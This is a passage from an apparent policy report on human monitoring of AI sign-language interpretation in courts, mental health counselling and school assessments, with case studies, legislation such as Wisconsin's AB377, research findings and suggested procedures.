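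Courts in California didn't keep to written limits either. The state's 2012 guidelines called for the deaf person's consent and an individual assessment. In 2016, a union of court interpreters interviewed interpreters who had worked in the pilot and found that courts had used video in settings that the guidelines described as unsuitable. The union had an interest in protecting jobs, but its members had also seen the hearings first-hand.

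Minnesota's experience suggests that a judge's discretion is a weak limit when the substitute is easy to book. AI may not spread as remote interpreting did, because remote interpreting still uses a qualified human and the pandemic gave courts an unusually strong reason to adopt it. A court that allows AI for scheduling hearings should publish how often it uses the software and for what, so that deaf people can see whether the exceptions are growing.

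### Wisconsin's bill to replace interpreters with AI

The Wisconsin Legislature's *2025 Assembly Bill 377* (2025), which came close to becoming law, would have made English the state's official language. It would also have let courts, and any other state or local body required to appoint an interpreter, provide "artificial intelligence or other machine-assisted translation tools" instead. The clause allowing this set no accuracy standard and did not require a test or a monitor.

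The bill was mainly about spoken languages, but it would have changed interpreter laws that also cover deaf people. In juvenile cases in municipal courts, for instance, a person can give up an interpreter only voluntarily, in open court and on the record. The bill kept that rule but made the right to an interpreter subject to the AI clause. A judge could apparently have replaced the interpreter with software without asking the person to give up the interpreter. Federal disability law would still have applied.

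The sponsors had a real problem to solve. Government Technology magazine reported that, according to the lawmakers who wrote a related bill, county courts spent more than $3.7 million on interpreters in 2023. Waukesha County's annual bill rose from $50,000 in 2014 to more than $182,000, and its clerk of court said the number of interpreters in the state who could attend in person had fallen sharply. Senator André Jacque, a sponsor of the AI bill, said rapidly improving technology would save local governments from "burdensome expenses", according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Legal Groups Warn AI Court Interpreters Could Jeopardize Rights* (2026).

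The state's analysis didn't support the promised savings. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Assembly Backs MAHA-Inspired School Food, English-Only Bills* (2026) reports that the Department of Administration called the long-term costs "indeterminate" and expected new administrative work to offset any modest reduction in interpreting fees. The American Translators Association (2025), whose members would lose work, predicted that errors would lead to appeals and overturned convictions, which also cost money. It blamed the shortage of qualified interpreters on budgets too small to attract them.

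The ACLU of Wisconsin (2026), a civil liberties group, warned that courts could use AI in criminal trials, cases to end a parent's rights and hearings about holding someone in a psychiatric hospital. It cited findings from the Stanford Legal Design Lab that AI had translated "trial" as "test" and confused pronouns, making it unclear who was accusing whom. Those examples come from translation between spoken languages. Jenny Buechner of the Wisconsin Association of the Deaf told senators that ASL also relies on movement and facial expression.

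The Assembly adopted two amendments. Wisconsin Public Radio describes the first as a ban on AI interpretation where someone is accused of a violent crime. The ACLU of Wisconsin read it in almost the opposite way, saying it appears to remove those defendants' right to a qualified interpreter. Since the two readings differ so much, the wording probably wasn't ready to become law. The second amendment would have allowed human interpreters to work by telephone or video in trials.

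Even under the more generous reading of the bill, a deaf mother at a custody hearing or a deaf man accused of theft could have had an AI interpreter. The bill would have saved fees by removing human interpreters, who in many courtrooms are the only people able to notice an error. Paying a qualified monitor would have used up much of the saving.

LegiScan's *WI AB377* shows that the Assembly passed the bill 51 to 45 on 15 January 2026, with one Republican joining the Democrats against it. A Senate committee backed it three to two on 11 March, and Jacque offered another amendment the following day. The bill failed on 23 March without a recorded vote of the full Senate. A narrower proposal, Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 292*, would have allowed AI "in lieu of or in addition to" an interpreter in civil cases. It never reached a floor vote, and its Senate companion failed on the same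 day as the main bill.

Wisconsin legislators wouldn't replace interpreters with software, but they did make remote interpreting the default for many civil hearings. *Gov. Evers Takes Action on Several Bills*, from the Office of Gov. Evers, announced a new law that requires interpreters to work remotely in civil proceedings, with some exceptions. According to the ACLU of Wisconsin, a party can object, and the court then decides whether the interpreter must come in person. Criminal cases and some others, including those about child protection and psychiatric commitment, keep the older rules.

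### A procedure for hearings

A qualified interpreter should interpret rights warnings, police interviews, pleas, testimony and custody decisions. The procedure below is for a short hearing without testimony, such as one to set a date, in a court that has already tested the software.

Before the hearing:

1. A qualified interpreter explains the software to the deaf person and asks whether he wants it. His lawyer can object too.
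2. The monitor talks to him for ten minutes without the software. If she finds his signing hard to follow, the court books a deaf interpreter and doesn't use AI.
3. The clerk gives the monitor the names, dates and charges, and checks the cameras, the stop button and the interpreter on call.
4. The judge asks about the monitor's qualifications, swears her in and tells everybody to stop when she does.

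During the hearing:

1. One person speaks or signs at a time. After each answer, nobody responds until the monitor signals that she has checked it.
2. The judge asks open questions and doesn't accept a nod as an answer.
3. If the monitor finds a serious error, the court reporter keeps the wrong sentence in the record and marks it as withdrawn. Deleting it would hide what the judge had read.
4. If the hearing turns to disputed facts, the judge stops using the software and waits for the interpreter.
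5. The deaf person talks to his lawyer only through a human interpreter, with the software and its recording switched off.

After the hearing:

1. Before the judge signs an order, someone who knows both languages checks the video of every answer that the order relies on.
2. The deaf person's lawyer gets the video and can have an independent interpreter examine it at the court's expense.
3. The clerk labels the AI text as machine output, so that nobody later quotes it as the person's own words.

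### Correcting a lost negation

In a hypothetical hearing, a judge is setting a new date for a deaf man who missed an appointment about an unpaid fine. She asks whether he received the court's letter. He signs "letter" and "receive" while shaking his head to say he did not, but the screen shows "I received the letter." The judge reaches for the form she uses to order an arrest.

The monitor presses the stop button and the screen goes blank. "Please stop the hearing," she says. "The last sentence is wrong. He shook his head, so he signed that he did not receive the letter." She signs this to him, and he confirms it.

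The judge asks the reporter to mark the sentence as withdrawn at 10.42 and enter the correction. Whether he received the letter is now a question of fact, so the software stays off and she contacts the on-call interpreter, who joins by video eight minutes later.

This time, the judge asks what he knew about the appointment. He signs that he moved in April and gave the court his new address at the front desk. The clerk finds the change-of-address form in the file, behind the letter the court had sent to his old flat. The judge puts the arrest form away and sets a date in June.

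## Monitoring in mental health counselling

A court mainly needs to know what a deaf person meant, but a counsellor also needs to know how the person signed it, because jumbled, repetitive or unusually slow signing can be a symptom. An AI interpreter that turns jumbled signing into clear English can hide an illness. The opposite mistake is to take a lifelong language problem for psychosis, the loss of contact with reality that occurs in illnesses such as schizophrenia.

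There seem to be no published studies of AI sign-language interpretation in counselling, so the evidence comes from human interpreters and clinicians.

### When clear English hides a symptom

Neil Glickman was a psychologist at Westborough State Hospital in Massachusetts, on a psychiatric unit for deaf people where more than half of the patients had severely dysfluent signing. In *Sign language dysfluency in deaf persons*, Glickman and Crump (2012) describe an exercise with a patient they call Silvia. She grew up with little schooling and very little exposure to sign language, and staff believed she also had schizophrenia.

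Five staff members who knew Silvia well separately translated the same video, in which an interviewer asks her about a ghost she seems to be talking to. Three of the five were certified interpreters with mental health experience. In one translation, Silvia says that she taught the ghost. In another, some people with no brothers "were arrested" and had to explain a lot. A third translator couldn't tell whether Silvia or the ghost had no brother.

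Comparing translations let the team stop assuming that patients must be making sense. After a session, someone might tell an interpreter, "you were making her sound much more clear than she really was". Glickman and Crump explain that when a patient jumps between topics, an interpreter who speaks as the patient often adds linking words without meaning to, which hides the jumps from the clinician. A language model is likely to add such links too.

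In an invented session, a counsellor asks a client how he slept. The table shows three ways of reporting his answer.

| Version | What the counsellor receives |
|---|---|
| Literal description | "Sleep none. Mother, father, fine, fine, father, mother." He looks at an empty chair and nods. "Tell me awake stay." |
| Smoothed rendering | "I didn't sleep. My mother and father are fine. They told me to stay awake." |
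| Interpreter's note | "He signed 'mother', 'father' and 'fine' quickly, in both orders. Those ASL signs share a handshape and differ mainly in where the thumb touches the body, so I can't tell whether he meant his parents. He nodded at the empty chair before signing 'tell me', and didn't show who told him." |

The smoothed version makes the client sound like a man with worried parents. The note gives the counsellor two things to ask about. The client may have been connecting signs by their form instead of their meaning, which the researcher Alice Thacker found in some deaf people with schizophrenia, according to Glickman and Crump's summary of her work. He may also have been answering somebody only he could see. Or he may have been tired and thinking about a phone call, so the counsellor should ask, "Who told you to stay awake?"

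A literal sign-by-sign transcript, or gloss, isn't enough by itself, because even fluent ASL looks broken in that form. Glickman and Crump give the example of a signer happily describing a birthday, whose account begins "ME HAPPY TODAY, WHY?" in gloss. A system that displayed its glosses could therefore make a healthy client look mentally ill.

Automatic spelling correction can hide symptoms too. Glickman and Crump describe a man whose signing declined after a brain injury in a car accident. He had deaf siblings and had attended a school for deaf children. He fingerspelled "school" as "S-C-O-O-L" and left letters out of his father's name. Many deaf people misspell English words, so these errors might mean nothing on their own, but together with slow signing and very short answers they could matter to a doctor. Software that uses context to correct fingerspelling would print "school", and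 the doctor would not see the error.

### When dysfluent signing looks like psychosis

Glickman and Crump list four common causes of dysfluent signing: neurological problems linked to the cause of deafness, language deprivation, later brain injury, and severe mental illness. They recommend assuming language deprivation unless there is evidence of another cause.

People with language deprivation often have a small vocabulary, leave out who did what, and move between past and present without saying so. Psychosis is more likely to produce bizarre ideas or thoughts with little connection between them. It also usually makes a person communicate less well than before, and medication may help with this. Some people have both, as Silvia probably did.

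A woman who never learned to mark time clearly when signing might describe her childhood and have the software print "I am six years old. My father is hitting me." A clinician who knows that she is 40 may suspect a delusion. A monitor could explain that the woman hasn't shown when this happened, and suggest using a calendar or family photographs to ask her.

Clinicians may see more deaf clients who have experienced language deprivation in future. Glickman, Crump and Hamerdinger (2020) argue in *Language Deprivation Is a Game Changer* that fewer deaf children now get good access to a natural sign language. They also discuss "language deprivation syndrome", a proposed diagnosis for the lasting difficulties that can follow such deprivation.

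*Misinterpretation of Psychiatric Illness in Deaf Patients* (Anglemyer and Crespi, 2018) describes two deaf men whom emergency doctors in Florida held against their will. The first, aged 26, came to hospital with anxiety and pain. There was no interpreter, and he grew frustrated and signed aggressively. He also told staff aloud that he had been "hearing voices" because of his pain. Staff injected him with a sedative and sent him to a psychiatric hospital, where he saw an interpreter nearly 12 hours later. He then gave a coherent account and denied hallucinating. The hospital discharged him the next morning but still recorded "unspecified psychosis".

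The second man, aged 30, answered a psychiatrist's written questions in writing when no interpreter was there, and his answers suggested bizarre delusions. Through an interpreter, he answered logically. He still said that aliens had abducted him as a child, but the hospital changed his diagnosis from schizophrenia to delusional disorder. An AI interpreter that replies only in written English would have left him with much the same problem as the psychiatrist's written questions.

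Two cases can't show how often this happens. Sarwar, Hamoudeh and colleagues (2025), in *Psychosis in the Deaf Population*, reviewed nine studies with 827 deaf or hard-of-hearing participants. They report rates of psychotic disorders from 28% to 58% in deaf psychiatric populations. Three of the studies compared deaf and hearing patients' diagnoses using hospital or public records:

- Black and Glickman (2006) found psychotic disorders in 28% of 64 patients from the Westborough deaf unit and 89% of 180 hearing inpatients.
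- Landsberger and Diaz (2010) found them in 43% of 30 deaf inpatients and 62% of 60 hearing inpatients, a difference that could be due to chance. Of those with psychosis, 38% of the deaf patients had the vague diagnosis "not otherwise specified", compared with 3% of the hearing patients.
- Pollard (1994) found 544 deaf or hard-of-hearing people among 84,437 public mental health records. Clinicians had deferred a diagnosis for 4.4% of them, compared with 1.5% of the general sample.

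The low figure at Westborough may mean that specialists were better at recognising language deprivation, but the deaf unit may also have admitted people with different problems. The other two studies suggest that clinicians were less sure about deaf patients. All three studies relied on recorded diagnoses, so they can't show how many of those diagnoses were wrong.

### What the monitor should tell the clinician

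An AI interpreter normally writes in the first person, as if the client were speaking. Glickman and Crump, drawing on the work of the psychologist Robert Pollard, explain that human interpreters can also report in the third person ("He says that his brother took the money"), describe the signing, or give glosses with an explanation. A monitor should be ready to use any of these methods when the software's sentence looks tidier than the client's signing.

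A human interpreter monitoring the AI should describe the patient's language and leave the diagnosis to the clinician. In one example, a psychologist assessing whether a patient is fit to stand trial asks if he knows the main job of a jury. The patient nods and mouths "travel", because the ASL signs for "jury" and "travel" look similar. An AI interpreter might print only "Yes". The human interpreter can tell the psychologist that the patient seems to have confused the signs, and ask if the psychologist would like to rephrase the question.

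Even a deaf interpreter can make a patient seem clearer than he is. A clinician asked one patient whether he remembered why he had come to hospital. A deaf communication specialist acted out the patient hitting staff, breaking a window and being arrested. This made the question understandable, but it also gave the patient the answer. The clinician needs to know about such changes before assessing the patient's memory.

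Glickman and Crump found no research comparing how well these ways of interpreting work, so their advice rests on clinical experience.

### Questions about suicide

Unlike English verbs, ASL verbs don't change form between past and present. A signer can set the time once, and it applies until she changes it. A client might begin with her divorce five years ago, and a minute later sign "want die" without repeating the date. If she is still describing the past but the software has lost the date, it prints "I want to die", and the counsellor calls an ambulance. If she has returned to the present and the software misses this, it prints "I wanted to die", and the counsellor may let her go home alone.

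Negation is just as important, because "I can't promise that I'll be safe" and "I promise that I'll be safe" call for opposite responses. A client can also show how strongly she feels through her facial expressions and the force of her movements, but the English words "I want to die" look the same whether she means a passing thought or an urgent wish.

The software can also mistranslate the counsellor's questions. If the counsellor asks, "Have you thought about hurting yourself?", an avatar might sign something closer to "Are you in pain?", and a client with a bad back would nod without knowing that the question was about self-harm.

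Even a correct translation may not show what a client means. Glickman and Crump describe Joe, a deaf man with a mild intellectual disability who told staff at his day programme and group home that he wanted to kill himself. The specialists at Westborough concluded that he was neither depressed nor suicidal. He was angry at living among people who signed badly, and had no better way to say so. The hospital's hearing staff could sign and thought they and Joe understood each other, until native signers joined the sessions and found frequent misunderstandings. As part of his treatment, Joe practised telling hearing people when he didn't understand them.

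A counsellor should treat any statement that suggests suicidal thoughts as serious. A clinician should ask the client about suicide directly, either in the client's sign language, if the clinician is fluent in it, or through a qualified interpreter. The questions should cover when the thoughts occurred, how strong they are now, and whether the client has a plan and the means to carry it out. The client should answer each question in their own words.

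### Signed questionnaires

Counsellors often measure depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about how often a person has had each of nine problems in the past two weeks. The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way, with seven questions. England's public talking-therapy programme uses both to help decide who can have treatment and to measure progress at each session, according to *The theoretical and practical determination of clinical cut-offs*. Both have British Sign Language versions, and the study calculated the cut-off scores at which a clinician using them should suspect a disorder.

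An avatar that translates the English PHQ-9 on the spot doesn't produce the BSL version. It might sign "several days" as "often", or word a question differently from one week to the next, so a client's score could change even if her mood stayed the same.

The last question on the PHQ-9 is about death and self-harm. In *Rapid Screening of Psychological Well-Being of Patients with Chronic Illness*, which didn't involve sign language, five clinical experts reviewed a version that read "I feel that I would better kill or hurt myself". They recommended asking instead about "thoughts" of being better off dead or of self-harm. A person who sometimes wishes not to wake up, but has no intention of killing herself, might say no to the first wording and yes to the second.

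Cut-offs also need testing in each language. *Validation of the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) as a screening tool* tested an Afaan Oromo version with 246 pregnant women in Ethiopia. A cut-off of eight, lower than the ten that English-speaking clinicians commonly use, correctly identified about 81% of the women with depression and 80% of those without it.

Making a signed version of a questionnaire takes similar care. In *The validation of the Short Warwick-Edinburgh Mental Well-Being Scale (SWEMWBS)*, Rogers, Dodds and colleagues (2018) translated a well-being questionnaire into BSL in six stages, then piloted it with 96 deaf signers. Rogers, Pilling and colleagues (2016), in *Translation, validity and reliability of the British Sign Language (BSL) version*, translated a general health questionnaire following an international translation standard, with extra steps for a visual language.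 Participants watched the signed questions online.

A carefully translated interview still doesn't replace a clinician. In *Psychometric properties of a sign language version*, Øhre, Saltnes and colleagues (2014) tested a structured psychiatric interview in Norwegian Sign Language on 41 patients. The interview's diagnoses agreed with those of expert clinicians 65% of the time.

If a questionnaire has a validated version in the client's sign language, the clinic can play the videos and let her select her answers on a screen, with no AI interpretation. Otherwise, an interpreter can go through the questions with her, and the clinician should note that the usual cut-off score may not apply.

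### Whether a machine is more private

In a small deaf community, a client may know the only local interpreter from the deaf club or a cousin's wedding. She may not want the interpreter to hear about her drinking or her marriage, even though interpreters have a duty of confidentiality. McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, a law firm's summary of US guidance on patients with limited English, says that providers should generally request a different interpreter if the patient and interpreter know each other. If no other interpreter is available, it is reasonable for the client to prefer a machine.

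A human monitor removes much of the privacy that AI interpretation can offer, because she sees everything an interpreter would see. In a small town, she may be the same person who would have interpreted the session.

The software creates its own privacy problem, since the company may store video that shows the client's face as she discusses her illness. Deleting the video immediately, as with SL2T, reduces this risk, but a separate recording for delayed review would still need protection. The clinic should tell the client where the video goes, who can watch it and when the company deletes it. If she won't accept any human monitor, she could still use the software for appointments and other practical matters, but the counsellor shouldn't base a diagnosis on its output.

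### Signing therapists, remote monitors and delayed review

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main problem | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing therapist | No interpreter or software between therapist and client | Few are available, and the client may know them | Assessment and continuing therapy |
| Remote monitor | Can come from another region | A third person still sees the session | Routine sessions with a fluent signer |
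| Delayed review | Experts can replay difficult signing | Needs a recording and comes too late for urgent risks | A second opinion before a diagnosis |

A signing therapist is usually the best choice. A few areas in England have offered talking therapy adapted for BSL users since December 2011. But a therapist who communicates easily with fluent signers may not understand a severely dysfluent one, as Joe's case shows. For these clients, Glickman and Crump recommend pairing a signing clinician with a communication expert, who would usually be deaf. They admit that most services may be unable to provide this.

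A remote monitor is less likely than a local one to know the client, but so is a remote interpreter, and with a remote interpreter no AI company needs to receive the video. Remote monitoring therefore makes sense mainly if the client wants the software for another reason, such as setting her own pace.

Delayed review has a good precedent at Westborough, where staff in the unit's later years routinely filmed patients and studied their signing together. A group can spend ten minutes discussing a doubtful sign, which nobody can do during a session. But if a client says in a session that she plans to kill herself, a review three days later won't protect her in the meantime.

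The Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force's *Interpreting with Integrity* (2024) recommends a human interpreter for any conversation that isn't low-risk. It lists mood and tone of voice among the causes of AI errors, and trauma and active psychotic episodes among the situations that need adaptation. On that advice, AI shouldn't interpret a psychiatric assessment, even with a monitor.

### Alabama's standard and the US health rule

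Alabama's detailed standard for interpreters in mental health services could also serve for monitors. *Certification of Mental Health Interpreters for Persons Who Are Deaf* (Alabama Department of Mental Health and Mental Retardation, 2003) requires licensed sign-language interpreters, or those eligible to work at an equivalent level, to complete 40 hours of training and 40 hours of supervised work in a clinical setting, then pass a written exam. The certificate lasts a year, and interpreters renew it with another 40 hours of clinical work, training or both.

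The content of the training matters as much as its length. Interpreters must know how to describe signing they can't interpret directly, discuss dysfluency with a clinician and convey emotional language without making it stronger. They must also know which client records they may keep. The state's interpreter training programme, MHIT, lists certified interpreters in other states, including Missouri and Montana, so a clinic elsewhere might find one to work by video.

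In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* requires a qualified human translator to review machine-translated text that is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care. It also requires review if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. The rule covers health programmes that receive federal money, among others.

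This requirement concerns written translation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* describes machine translation as "text-based", sometimes with audio, and a qualified translator as someone who translates between written English and another written language. ASL has no standard written form. A clinic that uses software to translate a consent form into Spanish therefore needs a human reviewer, but this requirement doesn't apply when an avatar interprets a suicide assessment.

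The clinic still has a separate legal duty to communicate effectively with deaf patients. In April 2026, the US health department's Office for Civil Rights announced that it had resolved two complaints from deaf patients under that duty (*HHS' Office for Civil Rights Secures Provider Compliance with Disability Rights Laws*, 2026). The health regulations also require a qualified interpreter for a disabled person to preserve the "tone, sentiment, and emotional level" of the original, which software fails to do if it turns a terrified answer into a calm sentence.

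### A procedure for sessions

A signing clinician, or a clinician with a qualified interpreter, should handle first assessments, diagnosis, questions about suicide, and all sessions with people whose signing is dysfluent or has recently changed. The procedure below is for a routine session with a fluent signer the counsellor already knows and who has asked to use the software. The clinic should have tested the software beforehand.

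Before the session:

1. The counsellor asks the client, through a qualified interpreter, why she wants the software. If she is avoiding a particular interpreter, the clinic first offers someone else.
2. The client sees the names of possible monitors and can reject any of them. She decides separately whether to allow a recording and whether the company may use it.
3. The monitor and counsellor meet for ten minutes to discuss the purpose of the session, the names of any medicines and how the client usually signs.
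4. If the client is at home, the counsellor writes down her address in case she needs emergency help. The clinic confirms which interpreter is on call.

During the session:

1. The counsellor asks one question at a time and watches the client, not the screen, until she has finished.
2. The monitor corrects serious errors. She also describes anything unusual about the signing, such as a change in speed or repeated glances at an empty part of the room.
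3. If the client mentions suicide, violence or abuse, or becomes confused, the counsellor stops the software and brings in the interpreter.

After the session:

1. The monitor and counsellor discuss any signing that was unclear. The client should know beforehand that they will do this.
2. The counsellor labels any AI text in the notes. Before using it to change a diagnosis or medication, she checks it with the client through a qualified interpreter.
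3. The clinic deletes the recording on the agreed date, unless the client has complained or asked to keep it.

### In an emergency

When someone may be in immediate danger, staff should use whatever communication they have while they contact a qualified interpreter by video. They can act on AI output that suggests danger, for example by calling an ambulance if it reads "I took all the tablets". They shouldn't rely on output that suggests safety, such as "I'm fine now", so somebody should stay with the client until the interpreter has asked again.

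This rule will cause some false alarms, and detaining someone because of a mistranslation seriously harms them. Once the interpreter has checked the client's answers, staff should promptly reverse any step they took because of an error.

US health rules take a similar approach to patients with limited English. In an emergency involving an imminent threat, staff may temporarily rely on an unqualified adult to interpret if no qualified interpreter is immediately available. When a qualified interpreter arrives, they must confirm or add to what the patient said. The exception was written for human helpers, but its time limit and later check would also suit software.

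In the SAFE-AI surveys, only 8% of respondents agreed that a machine interpreter is better than no interpreter, though most respondents were interpreters themselves.

A clinic should arrange interpreting for emergencies in advance. The Alabama Department of Mental Health (2010) certified community mental health centres only if they ensured that deaf people could get emergency care in a language suited to them. The interpreter should first tell the client where they are and why. The 26-year-old in Florida reportedly learned this only after he had been sedated and moved to another hospital.

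## Monitoring in educational assessment

A school usually has time for delayed review because it rarely has to decide within the hour where a deaf child will study. In counselling, by contrast, a suicidal patient may need help before an interpreter arrives.

An AI interpreter could do three different jobs in a test, and each can distort the score in its own way.

| Job | What the score should show | How AI can distort it | What the monitor compares |
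|---|---|---|---|
| Signing the questions | What the child knows | The signing gives away the answer or changes the question | The avatar's signing with the question and its correct answer |
| Translating signed answers for a marker | What the child knows | A misread answer looks like missing knowledge, or a polished one earns too many marks | The English with the video |
| Judging the child's signing | How well the child signs | The software corrects her mistakes | The video with the scoring guide |

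### When a signed question gives away the answer

Suppose an avatar asks a six-year-old to point to the triangle. Signers usually trace a triangle in the air, so a child who has never learned the word can match the movement to the picture and get the mark.

*Adaptation and pilot testing of the Early Learning Outcome Measure* (Young, Storbeck and colleagues, 2025) describes adapting a South African test for four- and five-year-olds into South African Sign Language. In one question, the child has to point to something above the table, but the signed instruction itself shows the position, giving away the answer. Other tasks depended on hearing, such as copying a rhythm tapped with a pencil. The team revised the test with a panel of 17 experts, then spent five days training 13 fluent signers to give it, of whom ten passed. An AI system that translated the original instructions straight into signing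 would skip both the revision and the training.

Even after this preparation, the pilot results were hard to interpret. Of the 29 deaf children who took the test, 72% scored in the lowest category, "falling far behind", compared with 28% of South African children overall. But answers to questions meant to measure the same ability weren't consistent enough, and scores in some areas changed a lot within a week. The researchers couldn't tell how much the low scores reflected the children's real ability, which language deprivation may have held back, and how much they resulted from the small sample. An untested AI interpreter would add another possible explanation for a low score.

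A signer can avoid giving clues by fingerspelling, but this may make the question harder, and exam authorities disagree about when to do it. JCQ's *Access Arrangements and Reasonable Adjustments* (2025), the rulebook for the main school exams in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in 2025–26, required interpreters to fingerspell technical terms. Signing them counted as malpractice because recognising the English terms is part of the assessment. The Scottish Qualifications Authority's guidance (SQA, 2011, revised 2024) tells interpreters not to fingerspell a technical term if they know a sign for it. An avatar that signs "photosynthesis" could therefore comply with the Scottish guidance but break JCQ's rules.

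One advantage of avatars is that somebody can check a recorded question before any child sees it. JCQ wants interpreters to work live so that they can use the candidate's regional signs, but it admits that exam boards then can't check their accuracy. It advises schools to film the interpreters. Quail (2022), in *Should invigilators have signing skills?*, quotes a school whose exam supervisors don't sign and so can't follow what the interpreter and pupil say to each other.

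Schools may open the question paper only an hour before the exam. That leaves little time to check an avatar's signing and replace a bad video, so the exam board would have to prepare and check the videos itself. The checker needs to know the subject as well as the sign language, or she won't notice when a sign shows what the answer looks like. If the checker notices only during the exam, the child has already seen the clue, so the question should not count towards the score.

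### Whether signing the questions changes scores

In *The Effects of American Sign Language as an Assessment Accommodation* (2011), Cawthon, Winton and colleagues tested 64 pupils aged 10 to 15 at six American schools for the deaf. Each pupil took a reading test and a maths test in written English, then a matched pair of tests with ASL added on DVD. Two deaf researchers, both native signers, made the recordings and fingerspelled some words whose signs would have revealed the meaning.

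The pupils averaged 41% in reading without ASL and 45% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. In maths they averaged 47% both times. These results offer some reassurance that careful human signing doesn't inflate scores, but they are weaker evidence that signing makes no difference. All the pupils took the English version first, so practice or tiredness could have affected their scores on the second. They could also ignore the signing and read the questions. The questions were about two school grades above their average reading level, so some pupils may have guessed in both versions. The researchers had no direct measure of how well the pupils knew ASL.

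On the reading test, better readers tended to gain less from the signing, and Cawthon and colleagues suggest that it may have distracted them. A later review, *Assessment accommodations on tests of academic achievement* (Cawthon and Leppo, 2013), also found that the effect of such help depends on the pupil's schooling and academic skills. A school should therefore let each pupil try signed questions in practice tests before deciding whether to use them.

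Higgins (2016) found little information on how best to translate English test items into ASL. The Guidelines for Accessible Assessment Project interviewed 46 pupils and found that they preferred signing based on ASL to signing that followed another language. This is evidence against using an avatar that signs in English word order.

A pupil who watches the passage of a reading test in ASL isn't reading it. JCQ bans interpreters from signing source texts, and SQA doesn't allow signing in the reading and writing parts of English exams. An app that translates whatever is on the page would sign the prohibited material too unless somebody switched it off.

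### When a misread answer looks like missing knowledge

Pupils in the American study marked their answers in printed booklets, so the study can't show what happens when software translates signed answers. Even a modest error rate in that translation could do a lot of damage.

Suppose a deaf child knows 28 of the 40 answers in a test with a pass mark of 27, and the interpreting software turns 10% of correct answers into wrong ones. Her expected score is 28 × 0.9, or 25.2, which is below the pass mark even though she knows enough to pass. She passes only if the software misreads no more than one of her 28 correct answers, and the chance of that is about 22% if the errors are independent. A hearing classmate who writes down the same 28 answers always passes. The deaf child would need to know 30 answers to have an expected score of 27.

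Software can also turn wrong answers into right ones. In a science test, a teacher might ask why a metal spoon gets hot in soup, and a child might sign only that the soup and the spoon are both hot. If the software prints "The soup heats the spoon by conduction," she gets full marks for an explanation she didn't give.

If this happened to 15% of the child's 12 wrong answers, her expected score would rise by 1.8, to 27. Across a class, the two kinds of error could cancel out, so the average would look right while many individual scores were wrong. A school has to compare each answer with the video to find out whether the software works.

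Scottish exams already have a human version of this check. Under SQA's rules, someone with suitable signing skills translates the filmed answers into English for the markers, without adding information. Reviewers fluent in BSL and English then compare the translations with the films. If a translation has missed something important, a senior examiner looks at the script again and can change the mark. Qualifications Scotland, which replaced SQA in February 2026, has told schools that the documents on one of its pages that still carry SQA's name remain valid (Qualifications Scotland, 2026).

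A school that used AI for the translation would need to change two parts of this process. The reviewers' stated aim is to make sure that pupils don't lose marks through translation mistakes, so the school would also need to tell reviewers to look for answers that the software had improved. SQA says not to film the interpreter who signs the questions, but if an avatar signed them, the school should save exactly what the pupil saw, because a wrong answer may be a correct reply to a badly signed question.

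Software that interprets signed exam answers has less use in England than in Scotland. Under the Joint Council for Qualifications' (JCQ) 2025–26 rules, pupils could sign an answer only if it was a single word or they could fingerspell it.

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, also limits automatic marking: it stated in January that AI can't be the only means of awarding marks, because its rules require human judgement (Ofqual, 2026). Ofqual updated its wider AI policy in July, so schools should check the current text. If translation software turns a right answer into a wrong one, a human marker who reads only the AI translation can't correct the error, even though this arrangement might seem to meet the requirement for human judgement.

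### Why a signing test should ignore the translation

In a test of a child's signing, an accurate translation of what the child meant can lead to the wrong score. Suppose a picture shows a boy giving a girl a ball, and a seven-year-old signs "boy", "girl", "ball" and "give". She doesn't move the last sign from one person's location to the other's, so she hasn't shown who gave the ball to whom. The software prints "The boy is giving the girl a ball." That is probably what she meant, but the test was meant to measure whether she could say it in sign language.

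Because of the inflated score, the school may decide that her language is developing normally and cancel her extra lessons. If she was showing early signs of language deprivation, nobody will notice until later, when it is harder to help.

AI interpretation can also lose detail that vocabulary tests record. DCAL's *BSL Vocabulary Test* gives one point for the exact sign, such as "carrot", and half a point for an alternative such as "vegetable". The teacher also notes whether the child signed, fingerspelled, spoke or wrote the answer. If a child signs "vegetable" and the software guesses "carrot" because the test often asks for it, the child gets a full point instead of half. If she fingerspells "carrot" because she has never learned the sign, the English text is the same as if she had signed it.

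The Kenyan trial of AI transcription could face this problem, but it responds to a real need. *Language experience in LSF development* describes an existing test of French Sign Language as too long and extremely difficult to score, and notes that no test of the language is in common use. Software might help an assessor find the right part of a recording, or count how often a child uses a certain sign. But the assessor should mark from the video, without reading a translation first.

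England is introducing a GCSE, a qualification usually taken at 16, in BSL itself. Ofqual doesn't expect JCQ's limit on signed answers to apply to this GCSE, and has set separate rules on using BSL as an adjustment. A translation that corrected a candidate's grammar without flagging the change would remove the evidence the examiner has to mark.

### Why software may misread children

A system trained mostly on television interpreters has learned from adults who sign clearly, face the camera and rarely cover their mouths. Young children often replace a difficult handshape with an easier one, make a sign in the wrong place, or leave out facial grammar they haven't learned yet. Their body proportions also differ from adults', so their movements may not match those the software learned.

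Deaf children's experience of language varies more than most hearing children's. *Instrument to evaluate the perception of minimal contrasts in Chilean Sign Language* reports that about 90% to 95% of deaf children have hearing parents who don't know sign language. One eight-year-old may have signed with deaf parents since birth, while another started last year and signs differently from most television interpreters.

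There seems to be no published test of a current sign-to-text system on children, so the size of the problem is unknown. The available results mostly show that software has difficulty with any signer it hasn't seen before, whether child or adult. Desai, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *ASL Citizen*, trained software to look up single signs in a dictionary, using 83,399 videos from 52 signers. With new signers, its first guess was right 63% of the time, and the right sign was among its first ten guesses 91% of the time. Newer systems may well do better. An adult using a dictionary can choose from ten suggestions, but a child in a test can't see that the software picked the wrong sign.

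*Sign Language Recognition, Generation, and Translation* (2019), a review of the field, cites work on recognising ASL in a game for deaf children. A game can make recognition easier by limiting what the child is likely to sign, whereas an open question such as "What happened in the story?" does not limit the answer in this way.

A school's own test of the software should therefore use children of the same ages and with similar language backgrounds.

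### What the law requires

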